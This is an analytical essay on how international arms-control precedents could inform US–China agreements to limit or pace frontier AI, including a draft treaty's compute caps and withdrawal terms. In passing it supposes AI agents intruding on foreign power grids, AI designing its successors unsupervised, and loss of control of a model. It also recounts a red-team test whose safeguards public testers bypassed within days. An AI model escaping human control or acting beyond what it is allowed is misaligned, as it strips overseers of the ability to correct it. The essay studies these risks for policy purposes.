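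The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 went further by regulating behaviour. American and Soviet warships often shadowed each other closely, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. Delegations made up largely of naval officers met in October 1971 and had an agreement by 25 May 1972. Ships had to keep out of each other's way, use agreed signals and avoid mock attacks, such as aiming guns at each other. Officers also met regularly to go through complaints.

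Both navies wanted fewer collisions, and the agreement didn't require either one to give up ships or limit where it sailed. It left out submerged submarines because their movements were too secret to discuss.

A similar agreement on AI might require developers to keep autonomous agents away from foreign power grids and to mark each agent's traffic so that victims could identify its owner. Enforcing it would be harder than at sea, where a captain could see which ship had aimed its guns. Scott Bessent says Trump and Xi also accepted a rule of conduct in Shenzhen, which was that humans should be involved in major military operations. He said it had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such a rule is easier to accept for that reason, but it also wouldn't slow anyone's AI development.

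### Disarmament by announcement

In August 1991 hardline Soviet officials tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. They failed, but US officials began to worry about who would control thousands of short-range nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union broke up. George H. W. Bush didn't want to wait for a treaty, so on 27 September he announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take short-range ones off its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin extended them in January 1992.

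The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives took thousands of weapons out of the field within about a year, whereas START I had taken nine years to negotiate. Bush could move quickly because the weapons had become a liability. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so the United States had little use for nuclear artillery in Germany, and withdrawing it made sense even if Moscow did nothing in return.

The two governments allowed no inspections, and outsiders still don't know how many short-range warheads Russia kept. The United States has since accused Russia of breaking some of its promises. Either country could also have withdrawn its promises without notice.

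This method would suit AI work that a government already considers too dangerous to allow. The US government might announce, for example, that no American company may let AI systems design their successors without human supervision, and invite China to do the same. The method would work much less well for a general slowdown, because the first country to move would give up something it valued and have no good way to see whether the other had followed.

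### Leaving a blocked forum

In November 2006 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons couldn't agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions. These weapons scatter many small bombs, some of which explode years later. Norway then invited willing governments to Oslo, where 46 of them committed in February 2007 to finishing a treaty by the end of 2008. After meetings in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, 107 governments adopted a text in Dublin in May 2008, and states began signing it that December.

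Tefera and colleagues identify four differences from the blocked talks. Governments agreed on the goal before they started negotiating, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes and included campaign groups. Governments at the Dublin conference knew they could be outvoted, although no vote was needed.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions was agreed quickly, but without the United States, Russia and China. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. The treaty relies mainly on annual reports from its members. Tefera and colleagues think it has still damaged the reputation of states that use the weapons. That effect is hard to measure, and it didn't stop Lithuania from leaving the treaty in March 2025 because of the threat from Russia.

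They recommend the same approach for autonomous weapons, where a large group of willing states already exists. It fits frontier AI less well, because a coalition without the United States and China could directly limit very little of the world's compute.

Such a coalition might still have influence if it included the countries that supply the chip industry, such as the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on only one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers. He proposes allowing only countries whose AI rules pass an international check to import advanced chips. But his plan includes the United States, and a coalition without the United States would be threatening the chip supply of a country that most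 of its members depend on for defence.

### Limits that change without a new treaty

Governments set up a process for protecting the ozone layer before they agreed on limits. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed them to research but required no cuts in the chemicals that scientists suspected of destroying ozone. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 then required richer countries to halve their use of the main chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), by the end of the 1990s.

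The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure is its most useful feature as a model for AI agreements. If the parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough to tighten limits on chemicals the protocol already covers. The change normally binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice and without ratification. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs in richer countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Adding a new group of chemicals takes much longer, because each country must ratify the amendment. Governments agreed on such an amendment in Kigali in 2016, but the US Senate didn't approve it until 2022.

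An AI treaty could use the same procedure to lower a compute cap as algorithms improve, but six months might be too long. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run at the old cap would be equivalent to one with about 70% more compute by the time the new cap took effect. The United States and China would also be unlikely to let other countries outvote them on their most valuable technology.

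Cuts to CFCs were much easier to accept because chemical companies could sell substitutes, whereas AI companies have no substitute for a more capable model. Finke adds that ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, so governments had time to spend the first stage on research. Because AI improves much faster, he would impose a cap at once and leave only the conditions for relaxing it to be settled later.

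### A treaty written in advance

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most detailed text so far. They accept that no government is ready to sign its 15 articles, but they want leaders to have a text available if that changes, much as negotiators in 1963 could draw on years of work on a test ban.

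| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training runs below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval in advance, monitoring and approved methods only |
| Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

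Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have been four times the limit. The chip rule is meant to make hidden training too slow to matter. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP even at their full theoretical speed.

The draft also restricts research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues dislike this but think it is necessary, because better algorithms would eventually let ordinary computers train dangerous models. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could track them through interviews and whistleblowers. They concede that an authoritarian government could abuse such powers, but consider superintelligence controlled by a few people a greater threat to freedom.

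At first, the United States and China would be the only members of the governing council, and each would have a veto. The head of a technical body could tighten a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. This is much faster than the Montreal procedure, but a disagreement between the two countries would leave the old limit in place. A cap that fell automatically each year unless both agreed to stop it would avoid this problem.

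If a project threatened to produce superintelligence, members of the agreement could respond with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. Other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. This would turn something like Mutual Assured AI Malfunction into law. The US Senate and China's leaders seem very unlikely to promise not to retaliate for an attack on data centres in their own countries.

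Scher and colleagues also describe six stages through which governments might reach such a treaty. They call the sequence hypothetical and give no dates.

1. The United States and China declare that they won't be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also start tracking chips and researching verification.
2. They set up secure channels, disclose their most consequential AI systems to each other every year, and give notice of large training runs.
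3. They negotiate the limits and test the inspections.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe while governments prepare for its effects.
6. The world builds it under international supervision.

Washington and Beijing could begin the first two stages without a treaty. The third would be much harder because they would be negotiating over capabilities they want to keep.

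### Relaxing a limit, or leaving it

Before a government signs a limit on AI, it will want to know how the limit could end. Finke looked at treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment, and found none that specified when its purpose would be fulfilled and its restrictions could end. He wants a condition for ending restrictions that accurately shows whether the danger has fallen, that all sides can check, and that leaves governments enough control that they will stay in the agreement.

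No simple condition does all of this. Everyone can check a fixed end date, but companies could spend the period preparing to race once it passed. If the limit ended after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident. Tests can also mislead. In one case Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get past an AI system's safeguards, and none found a method that worked on all ten forbidden requests. When the developer opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

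He therefore recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the cap. If governments couldn't agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This gives the least worried government a lot of bargaining power, because it only has to wait. A fixed cap would also become less effective in the meantime as algorithms improved.

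Finke bases his four-month notice period for withdrawal on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. Members would want to be free to resume development before it opened. He assumes that a run at the cap needs roughly one American frontier data centre. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale centre is 12 months, but the quickest frontier facility so far took about four. If the notice period were 12 months, members could remain bound for eight months after a centre built that quickly was ready.

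The right notice period would change with construction times. If builders became faster, or a lower cap meant a smaller data centre was enough, four months would be too long. If members could reliably track outsiders' chips, they would have earlier warning and could accept a longer period. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

Scher and colleagues would require a departing country to give 12 months' notice and to hand over or disable its large groups of chips. They worry about members leaving to race, while Finke worries mainly about outsiders catching up. Between the United States and China, a member leaving to race is the bigger danger. After a four-month notice period, a country with 100,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about another month.

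But a government that had decided to race would be unlikely to give up its chips first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions didn't stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest stronger safeguards, either installing switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips or moving the chips to third countries that could seize them.

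### The approaches compared

| Approach | Speed | Members | Verification | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 6 months from proposal to signature | United States and Soviet Union | Test messages | Binding, but limits no weapons |
| Incidents at Sea | 7 months from first meeting, 4 years from proposal | United States and Soviet Union | What each navy sees, plus regular meetings | Binding, without a Senate vote |
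| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | 8 days between announcements | United States and Soviet Union, then Russia | None | Political promises only |
| Oslo Process | 22 months | Over 100 states, without the United States, Russia or China | Mainly annual reports | Binding on members |
| Montreal Protocol | 2.5 years after the Vienna Convention | Nearly every state | Reports on production and trade | Binding, including later adjustments |
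| Scher draft | Text ready, but no talks | United States and China first, then others | Inspections, chip tracking and intelligence | Would be binding, with force as a last resort |

The nuclear initiatives and the Montreal Protocol are the only cases here in which the leading powers quickly gave up something they already had. Short-range nuclear weapons had lost much of their military value by 1991, and companies were finding replacements for CFCs. Frontier AI is becoming more valuable, so both are weaker precedents for a quick AI agreement than they first appear.

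### Calls for a slower pace in 2026

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026), but did not ask for an immediate halt.

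Lifland and colleagues, who work with the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggest starting with American regulation and extending it to other countries. They expect this to slow China too, partly because the methods Chinese companies could steal would be less advanced.

Company leaders joined in on 12 September, when Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In a passage Qian quotes, he argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Leaders of OpenAI and other companies also made commitments, according to the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026) that Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge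 to embed outside evaluators in the company.

Given how far Chinese labs lag behind American ones on average, Amodei's rule would allow a slowdown of about seven months. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Both estimates could be too low, because Chinese labs learn a lot from American releases.

ChinaTalk distinguishes between two ways to slow down. Limits on compute or automated research would use up some of the American lead, though probably not all of it. Holding back finished models for longer testing would use up less of it. If following American releases saves Chinese labs six months of work, a six-month delay would deprive them of roughly six months of new models to follow. But it wouldn't slow development inside American companies, so it would do little to reduce the risk of losing control of a model before its release.

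Neither government seems to have answered the employees' letter directly. Trump's speech in Shenzhen against "globalist regulation" amounts to refusing international limits, though he also said there that AI's dangers needed care, Veja reports. Xi called for coordination on safety but not for a slower pace.

### Do weak agreements lead to stronger ones?

Many sceptics think honest countries would keep even a modest agreement while others broke it. Force Distance Times (2024), an American newsletter, warned that Beijing would offer cooperation on AI safety in return for American technology and data, sign agreements that made US companies less competitive, and then break them. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, also expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith, but he still supports narrow talks. The R Street Institute also supports crisis channels, and values the Moscow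 hotline for keeping adversaries in contact, not for leading to treaties.

A weak agreement can also falsely reassure the public. The partial nuclear test ban of 1963 weakened public demand for a complete ban, and a declaration about human control of AI could similarly persuade voters that their governments had dealt with the problem.

Supporters reply that early agreements build habits and institutions. Belfield argues that the structures governments have already created will generate pressure to close loopholes and stop countries from free-riding. MacCarthy and Schonander think the technical talks they propose could grow into a wider network of specialists from many governments, though they don't want it to regulate anyone.

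Limited agreements have sometimes led to stronger ones. The Montreal Protocol became much stricter within five years, and Washington and Moscow followed their hotline with agreements on nuclear accidents in 1971 and naval incidents in 1972. But their 1991 promises to cut short-range nuclear weapons never became a treaty, and no agreement limits those warheads today. The Montreal Protocol had regular scientific reviews and a procedure for tightening its limits, while the 1991 initiatives had neither. A US–China channel for reporting AI incidents would be more likely to lead to stronger agreements if the two governments had to meet every year, compare the incidents they had reported and decide whether to widen the rules.

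The argument about cheating is strongest against an unverified cap on AI training, because a country that obeyed the cap could fall behind without knowing why. It is much weaker against a hotline, which doesn't require anyone to give up any capability. A rival could still lie over the hotline, as Soviet officials lied about their missiles in Cuba, so each government would need its own evidence before relying on what the other said.
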